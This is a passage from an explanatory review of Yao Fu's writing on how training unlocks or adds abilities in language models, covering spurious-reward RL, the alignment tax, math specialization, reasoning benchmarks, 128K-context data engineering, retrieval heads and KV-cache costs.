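Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the gain from them must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of reasoning in Python code, which it wrote but couldn't run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest, and training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. The random and incorrect rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, which presumably lacked this habit.

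Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers used baselines that were too low. The untrained Qwen models score higher in their official releases and in standardized evaluations, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing could produce the same gains without any training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant one sometimes raised its score a lot. This criticism casts doubt on the 21.4-point gain, but it doesn't support injection, since it means the base model was even more capable than it had seemed.

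*Spurious Rewards* is also weak evidence about what correct rewards do, because Qwen was already unusually good at these problems. *Model-Task Alignment Drives Distinct RL Outcomes* (2025) reports results on tasks that were harder for models. On SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 1.5% to 42.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.8% to 21.0%. With random rewards, Qwen reached only 10.2% and Llama fell to zero. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards therefore did more on these puzzles than bring out an existing habit.

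Qwen had probably seen some of the math test questions before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. But memorized questions can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards also raised its score on a set of made-up arithmetic operations from 27.2% to 53.6%, and the researchers found no sign of leakage there.

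### When training extends what a model can solve

The puzzle results are the strongest numerical evidence for injection, but a base model that scores 1.5% can still solve a few puzzles, and reinforcement learning needs those successes. If every attempt fails, every attempt gets the same reward, and the model has nothing to learn from. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled study in which training worked best on problems at the edge of a model's competence, neither already solved nor impossible for it. Yang tried to get around the shortage of successes by giving an 8-billion-parameter model the physical setup of problems it almost never solved. The hints changed the model's behavior during training, but Yang couldn't show that training with them helped on new problems more than ordinary training did.

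Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's 20 models included a successor, ProRL v2, which was trained on a broader mix of subjects than most of the others. At 8,000 tokens, the limit used in its training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing answers within the limit. This is evidence against a large expansion, at least in physics, though eight samples per problem could miss a small one.

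*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the opposing case, arguing that reinforcement learning improves small skills the model already has until they combine into solutions the base model could not produce. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. Sampling the base model a thousand times would almost certainly not produce a solution, even though training only made existing steps more reliable.

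Whether to call this unlocking or injecting is largely a matter of definition. Fu's distinction works well for a habit like writing Python but badly for long problems, because solving them depends mostly on reliability. For the open models in these studies, reinforcement learning mostly made existing skills more reliable. These models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and Shao and colleagues limited their conclusion to the amounts of compute that open-source developers use. The results are much weaker evidence about the largest models and training runs.

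### The alignment tax

The essay's second claim is that tuning weakens some abilities as it improves others. According to Fu, Peng and Khot, text-davinci-002 lost some of its in-context learning ability in exchange for better zero-shot answers, and ChatGPT lost nearly all of it in exchange for the ability to keep track of a conversation. They thought OpenAI hadn't intended the first tradeoff. The second was their impression from using the models, since worked examples in the prompt seemed to affect ChatGPT less than they did text-davinci-003.

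They borrowed the term "alignment tax" from OpenAI but used it more broadly. OpenAI meant that aligning a model only on customers' tasks could make it worse at some academic language tests. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing a small fraction of GPT-3's pretraining data into the reinforcement learning stage, and in several cases the tuned model beat GPT-3.

Ye and colleagues tested the trade directly in their comparison of six GPT models. Text-davinci-002 beat code-davinci-002 on two kinds of task, judging whether sentences mean the same and working out what a pronoun refers to. On the others it was similar or worse, particularly with examples in the prompt. The following accuracies are for judging the sentiment of laptop reviews towards particular features:

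| Model | No examples (%) | One example (%) | Three examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 92.9 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 86.4 | 86.1 | 85.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 85.6 | 89.0 | 90.8 |

Text-davinci-002 gained nothing from examples, as the essay would predict, but it was also worse without them, so on this task it lacked the zero-shot skill it was supposed to have gained in exchange. The claim that ChatGPT lost nearly all its in-context learning looks even weaker. The developer version, gpt-3.5-turbo, gained about five points from three examples, more than text-davinci-003 or even code-davinci-002 did. This is one dataset, the sample for code-davinci-002 was small, and gpt-3.5-turbo was newer than the ChatGPT of December 2022, but the gain is still hard to reconcile with the claim.

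Anthropic had already found that the alignment tax depends on model size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported severe losses in small models after RLHF, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better on zero-shot tests and equally well with examples in the prompt. RLHF also improved the programming of models first fine-tuned on code. Bai and colleagues warned that experiments on small models could mislead people about large ones, and suggested that large models forget less when they learn something new.

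Small models still lose some abilities during RLHF. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and found that its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse as its reward rose, while its common sense improved at first and then declined. The best remedy they found was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF, which gives up some of the reward to recover some of the lost ability. On two of three benchmarks, this beat OpenAI's approach of replaying pretraining data, even with four times as much replayed data as RLHF data. The replayed data was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, which may be why replaying it didn't preserve more of the model's abilities.

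The measured size of the tax also depends on the starting point. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on general tests minus its score after safety training, so a negative tax is an improvement. Lin and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, so their measure includes losses from RLHF but not from instruction tuning. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can give different results for the same model.

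Recent measurements vary widely by task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes eight runs of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. On average, scores changed by −0.55 for extracting information (too little to detect), −3.52 for producing JSON (a structured data format), and −30.16 for a routing task. Extraction scores barely changed even though the preference data had no direct examples of it, while JSON got worse despite 171 related examples, so the losses aren't simply a matter of models forgetting what the tuning data leaves out.

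In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health than a model trained with the same compute on only the usual data, with a statistically significant loss on three. It did better on nine of ten health and mental-health tests, with especially large gains in factual accuracy and avoiding errors. These tests don't measure general ability in subjects such as math, so the added conversations could still have reduced it. But together with Anthropic's results for larger models, these results fit badly with a general law that tuning trades ability for alignment.

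### Trading general ability for math

Fu's own experiments deliberately caused a much larger loss of general ability. In the specialization paper, presented at ICML in 2023, Fu and colleagues tested how good a small model could get at math if they disregarded its other abilities. They had code-davinci-002 write 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K training questions and kept the ones with correct answers. They then trained the instruction-tuned Flan-T5 to match the probabilities that code-davinci-002 gave to its five most likely tokens at each step. They measured general ability on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 26 difficult reasoning tasks, with and without chain-of-thought.

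| Flan-T5 parameters | GSM8K (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, chain-of-thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |

Math performance improved at every model size, and most of the gains carried over to three other sets of word problems, though the largest model got worse on one of them. Because performance rose smoothly with size, Fu and colleagues suggested that chain-of-thought might not be an emergent ability.

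They explained the losses by arguing that a small model has limited capacity, so it has to give up general ability to get better at math. The timing doesn't fit this very well. Chain-of-thought performance on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed almost at once, while math improved gradually over the rest of training. The scores of zero are also odd, because many of these tasks are multiple choice and guessing would score above zero. The models had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form, and may still have had some of the ability. If so, narrow tuning can suppress abilities without removing them, the reverse of how instruction tuning brings out abilities a model already has.

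One experiment in the paper supports the essay's account of text-davinci-002. When Fu and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on questions preceded by worked examples, it could answer with or without examples. When they tuned it on questions alone, its zero-shot answers improved but its in-context learning gradually weakened. They advised mixing the two formats. This tradeoff comes from the format of the tuning data, and developers can avoid much of it.

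The thesis lists another of Fu's 2023 pieces, *A Stage Review of Instruction Tuning*, among its influences. Fu writes in the thesis that the mixture of instruction data is the key to both unlocking zero-shot generalization and keeping a model's abilities balanced.

In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (2023), Fu, Peng, Khot and Lapata had models negotiate with each other and try to improve without tuning, using another model's criticism supplied in the prompt. Only some models kept getting better. According to the thesis, a model had to be strong enough to understand the rules and aligned enough to respond to the feedback. Alignment training seems to have helped these models learn from what was in the prompt. In the essay, Fu had thought that ChatGPT traded away a similar ability.

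## Later writing on reasoning, training data and long contexts

By the spring of 2023, developers could turn an open base model into a decent chatbot fairly cheaply, and small models such as Alpaca and Vicuna seemed to chat about as well as GPT-3.5. If tuning only brings out what a base model can already do, pleasant conversation is weak evidence of the base model's quality. In *Towards Complex Reasoning*, an essay released on 1 May, Fu (2023) proposed complex reasoning as a better way to tell strong models from weak ones, and called it the Polaris, or North Star, of language models.

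As evidence, Fu cited OpenAI's remark in its GPT-4 announcement that the difference from GPT-3.5 was subtle in casual conversation and clear only once a task became complex enough. Fu also hoped that language models would become a computing platform, like an operating system, on which people could build other applications. Such a model would have to carry out complicated instructions while working with tools and users, so it would need to reason well. The essay covers how to train, prompt and evaluate models for reasoning.

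### Measuring the gap

One company's remark about two of its own models isn't much to go on. Later that month, Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, compared 19 models on six benchmarks, including C-Eval, a set of 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. They preferred prompts with a few worked examples, because zero-shot tests can underrate base models. They counted only final answers, on the grounds that a model with badly wrong steps rarely reaches the right one. Where a published score existed they copied it, so the testing conditions varied. These are some of the scores from May 2023, in percent:

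| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0 | 42.5 | 86.4 |
| PaLM-2 | 80.7 | 34.3 | 78.3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 74.9 | not tested | 67.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 66.6 | 19.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 65B | 50.9 | 10.6 | 63.4 |
| Llama 7B | 11.0 | 2.9 | 35.1 |

Llama 65B, the best open model at the time, was only four points behind gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects that tests knowledge as well as reasoning. On GSM8K it was 24 points behind. That fits Fu's idea that reasoning separates models that otherwise look similar.

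Fu and colleagues advised open developers to build better base models and explore RLHF. They thought RLHF might bring Llama 65B close to ChatGPT, because Llama 65B performed almost as well as code-davinci-002, which they considered ChatGPT's base model. It scored 16 points lower on GSM8K, and they presumed this was because Llama had not been trained on code, but its training data did include code. An open reproduction of that data, which Fu used in 2024, is 4.5% code from GitHub. This is close to PaLM's 5%, which the 2022 essay had counted as evidence for the role of code.

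They also overstated the case for RLHF. Five of the six models they ranked highest had been trained with it, but those five came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which differed from open developers in many other ways.

Benchmarks like these soon stopped separating the best models. In the 2025 thesis, Fu wrote that frontier models were saturating even olympiad-level datasets and that open models were catching up, so researchers needed hard tests drawn from the real world. Fu also thought scaling up on text was probably reaching its limit because there wasn't enough data.

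In a summary on the blog, online by September 2024, Fu thought developers had used up most of the easy web text, and that what was left would not increase training data by another order of magnitude. Video could, but it seemed to improve perception rather than reasoning. Fu saw more promise in reinforcement learning, which nobody had yet scaled up, especially if models kept exploring and learning from fresh feedback. Fu gave reinforcement learning a bigger role here than in the 2022 essay, and developers later scaled it up.

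### Strict proofs

The 2022 essay *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* ended with a list of things GPT-3.5 could not do. One was to correct certain errors. ChatGPT kept describing 3599 as prime while also stating that it equals 59 × 61. Another was formal reasoning. Fu, Peng and Khot thought GPT-3.5 did well when a little vagueness was harmless, as in a pizza recipe or a proof sketch. It could not write a strict proof, in which every step has to be right. They left open whether a language model should do formal reasoning itself or pass it to a symbolic system, as it might use Python to add numbers.

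Language models can now write such proofs. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full proofs. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, combines a language model that helps write proofs in the language of Lean with Lean itself, a symbolic system that checks every step. The essay had treated language models and symbolic systems as alternatives.

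### A theory of training data

Before writing that text was running out, Fu had asked what makes some text better for training than other text. In an essay on data engineering published on 5 September 2023, Fu (2023) pointed out that researchers wanted "better data" without defining what they were trying to optimize.

For pretraining, Fu argued that developers should choose the mix of sources, the format and the order of the data so that the model learns as fast as possible. Fu suggested measuring this by grokking, the point at which a model suddenly stops memorizing examples of a skill and starts to generalize. If a model learns to add three-digit numbers after 10 billion tokens of one mixture but needs 20 billion of another, the first is better for that skill. For instruction tuning, the aim was to find the smallest set of instructions and responses that covers as much as possible of what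 users want.

Fu hoped to combine the two into "predictable scaling". Given the training data, model size and training method, developers could predict the loss, the score on every task and people's preferences before running anything. The essay states the problem but, as Fu acknowledges, proposes no specific methods. In the thesis, Fu reports that developers can forecast some results, such as scores on the programming test HumanEval, but this is still far from predicting scores on every task from the data mixture.

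Grokking is also an awkward measure. Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of emergence applies here too, since when a skill seems to appear can depend on how the test is scored. A data mixture may also speed up one skill and slow down another, so comparing mixtures requires deciding how much each skill matters.

### Reaching 128,000 tokens

Fu ran into both problems in a study of long contexts, *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (Fu, Panda and colleagues, ICML 2024). The team wanted a model that could find information anywhere in 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. They took two Llama 2 models, which Meta had pretrained on about 4,000 tokens at a time, and continued pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of 80,000 tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model on sequences of 64,000. The only notable change they made to the architecture was to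 a setting in the position encoding, which keeps track of word order.

Fu and colleagues put most of their work into the data. They used SlimPajama, the open reproduction of Llama's training data. They say OpenMoE, an open mixture-of-experts project that Fu worked on, used it too. Books and code tend to be long, so adding long documents indiscriminately changes the subject matter as well as the length. They therefore kept each source's share fixed and, within each source, raised the proportion of sequences longer than 4,000 tokens from about 30% to 70%. Adding more books instead made the model worse at predicting code, and adding more code made it worse at predicting books.

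Their main measure was the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model has to repeat an unrelated sentence hidden in a long document. They also asked the model questions about the plots of whole books.

| Model | Needle test | Book questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.1 | 37.4 |
| Llama 2 13B with the new recipe | 90.0 | 31.1 |
| Llama 2 7B with the new recipe | 88.0 | 27.4 |
| LongLoRA 7B | 70.0 | 24.3 |
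| YaRN Mistral 7B | 57.4 | 26.3 |

Both of their models beat GPT-4 Turbo at finding the needle but scored six to ten points lower on books, so the claim to have closed the gap holds only for the needle test. YaRN Mistral did worse than LongLoRA at finding the needle but slightly better on books. These results suggest that finding a sentence is only a small part of understanding a long text.

Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about five days on eight 80 GB Nvidia A100 chips. It used 5 billion tokens, while earlier teams had used 400 billion or more. The model gained most of its retrieval ability from the first 500 million tokens. After 5 billion, it could also handle texts longer than those it had trained on, but by 10 billion it had started to lose this ability.

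Fu and colleagues concluded that a model mostly learns to use distant text during its original pretraining, and that a little more training unlocks the ability at greater lengths. The 500 million tokens of additional training equal 0.025% of the roughly 2 trillion on which Meta pretrained Llama 2. Fu made the same argument about unlocking abilities in 2022, with a similarly small share of additional training.

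The argument has the same weakness as before, because a small dataset can teach something new. The kind of data also mattered. A model trained on the original mixture, without the extra long documents, reached nearly the same loss but did badly on the needle test. If the ability was already there, the right data was needed to bring it out. The result also shows how hard predictable scaling would be, since even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have predicted the difference on the needle test.

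### Retrieval heads

Two months later, a study of models' attention heads gave better evidence for the unlocking view. A transformer's layers contain many of these heads, each of which weighs the earlier tokens and passes on information from some of them. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), with Fu as last author, looked for the heads that find the needle.

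They watched each head as the model repeated the needle. They counted a token as copied by a head if it was part of the needle, the head attended to it most, and the model produced it next. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies, so a head that copies nine of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with the needle at different depths in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

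In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads passed, and about 45% to 73% never copied anything. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads were active whatever the needle was, while weaker ones responded only to certain words or contexts.

The scores of a base model's attention heads correlated at more than 0.8 with those of its descendants, whether developers had extended its context, tuned it for chat or turned it into a mixture of experts. This supports the unlocking view much better than a comparison of dataset sizes does, because it shows that the later models kept using the same heads as the base model. It doesn't show that the base model could already use those heads reliably at 128,000 tokens.

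Wu and colleagues then disabled the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, and every model's needle score fell below 50. Disabling random heads did much less damage. With the strongest heads disabled, a model might mention the sandwich from a sentence about eating one in Dolores Park but leave out the park. With more disabled, it gave fluent but wrong answers, such as advice to visit the Golden Gate Bridge. Answers to questions about recent news articles also got worse.

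Chain-of-thought reasoning also depended on retrieval heads. Without them, Mistral-7B-Instruct did about as well on GSM8K and two other benchmarks when it answered directly, but much worse when it wrote out its reasoning, because it lost track of details in the question. Part of the skill in step-by-step reasoning is apparently just looking back at the right place in the text. The 2022 essay had relayed Peter Liu's suggestion that code teaches models to connect distant parts of a text. Retrieval heads would be a natural place to look for that effect, but Wu and colleagues didn't test whether code helps them form.

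*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the method to identify retrieval heads, then optimizes those heads with the aim of improving long-context models.

### What a long context costs

The ability to read 128,000 tokens is of limited use if few people can afford it. In *Challenges in Deploying Long-Context Transformers*, Fu (2024) traced nearly all the extra cost of long contexts to the size of the KV cache, where a transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them as it generates text. The paper has a blog version, Fu's inference-optimization essay of May 2024, which shares its goal of making a million tokens as cheap to serve as 4,000.

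The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

Fu's example is Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, 60 layers, 8 key-value (KV) heads and a head dimension of 128, which stores each number in 2 bytes. Each token therefore takes 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes of memory. The first 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. A context of 4,000 tokens needs about 0.98 GB, and one of 100,000 tokens needs about 24.6 GB.

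If a company runs the model on two A100s, which have 160 GB of memory between them, the weights take up 68 GB and leave 92 GB for caches. That is enough for about 93 users with 4,000 tokens each, but fewer than four with 100,000. Fu gives more than 100 users and five, because a subtraction error in the paper leaves 122 GB of spare memory. The error does not affect the 25-to-one ratio between the number of users at the two lengths. At a million tokens, a single user's cache would be about 246 GB, more than three A100s can hold.

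Memory isn't the only cost. Fu also estimated the least time that a single A100 would need, assuming software that used the chip perfectly:

| Step | 4,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 0.89 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Writing a 250-token answer | 8.5 seconds | 9.8 seconds |
| Swapping one user's cache for another's | not needed | 1.1 seconds |

Generating text gets only slightly slower because the chip has to read all the model's weights for each new token anyway, and the weights are much larger than the cache. Newer chips speed up every step but don't close the gap between short and long contexts, so Fu argued that the cache had to shrink.

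Wu and colleagues proposed that if only about 5% of attention heads are retrieval heads, which look up information in the context, a system might discard most of what the other heads store. They didn't test this.

Another way is to store each number in fewer bits. *UltraQuant* (2026) compares 4-bit and 8-bit caches. The 8-bit version ran out of room at around 40,000 tokens of input and began discarding and recomputing users' caches, while the 4-bit version kept its speed over the same range. With short contexts, 8 bits could be faster, because converting the 4-bit numbers back takes time. In Fu's example, going from 16 bits to 4 would make room for about 15 users at 100,000 tokens, which is a big improvement but still far from 93.

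### Long contexts and retrieval

A model's own knowledge stops when its training data does, and users can't check where it came from. A model that can take in whole documents offers one solution, but in 2022 Fu, Peng and Khot wanted to use search. They listed the lack of internet access among GPT-3.5's limits and hoped to move knowledge out of the model altogether. They also thought that a model that only had to reason could be much smaller, and might one day run on a phone. In the FAQ, they said that language models would not replace search engines, and that search should handle the knowledge while the model handled the reasoning.

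Long contexts are compatible with much of this plan, since the knowledge still comes from outside the model and a user can check the answer against the document. With a search system, the model receives only a few passages selected in advance, which may not include the important one. A long-context model receives the whole document, and its retrieval heads search for the relevant part. This should help most when the evidence is scattered through a document. It doesn't help when the user doesn't know which document to open, and 128,000 tokens is a tiny fraction of what a search engine covers.

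Search also uses far fewer computing resources for a single question. In the Yi-34B example, giving the model 4,000 tokens of retrieved passages instead of a 100,000-token document cuts the cache by a factor of 25. The difference is smaller when someone asks many questions about one document, because the model has to process it only once if there is enough memory to keep the cache.

A long context doesn't guarantee a good answer either, as the book questions showed. In the thesis, Fu describes research on retrieval and on long contexts as moving towards the same problem: reasoning about what the model has read. For retrieval, that means judging whether a source is credible, and for long contexts, combining information from several places. In one of Fu's examples of a complex task, a model uses both skills to find out which of two language models scores higher on MMLU. It searches the web,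 opens a page about each, extracts the scores and compares them.
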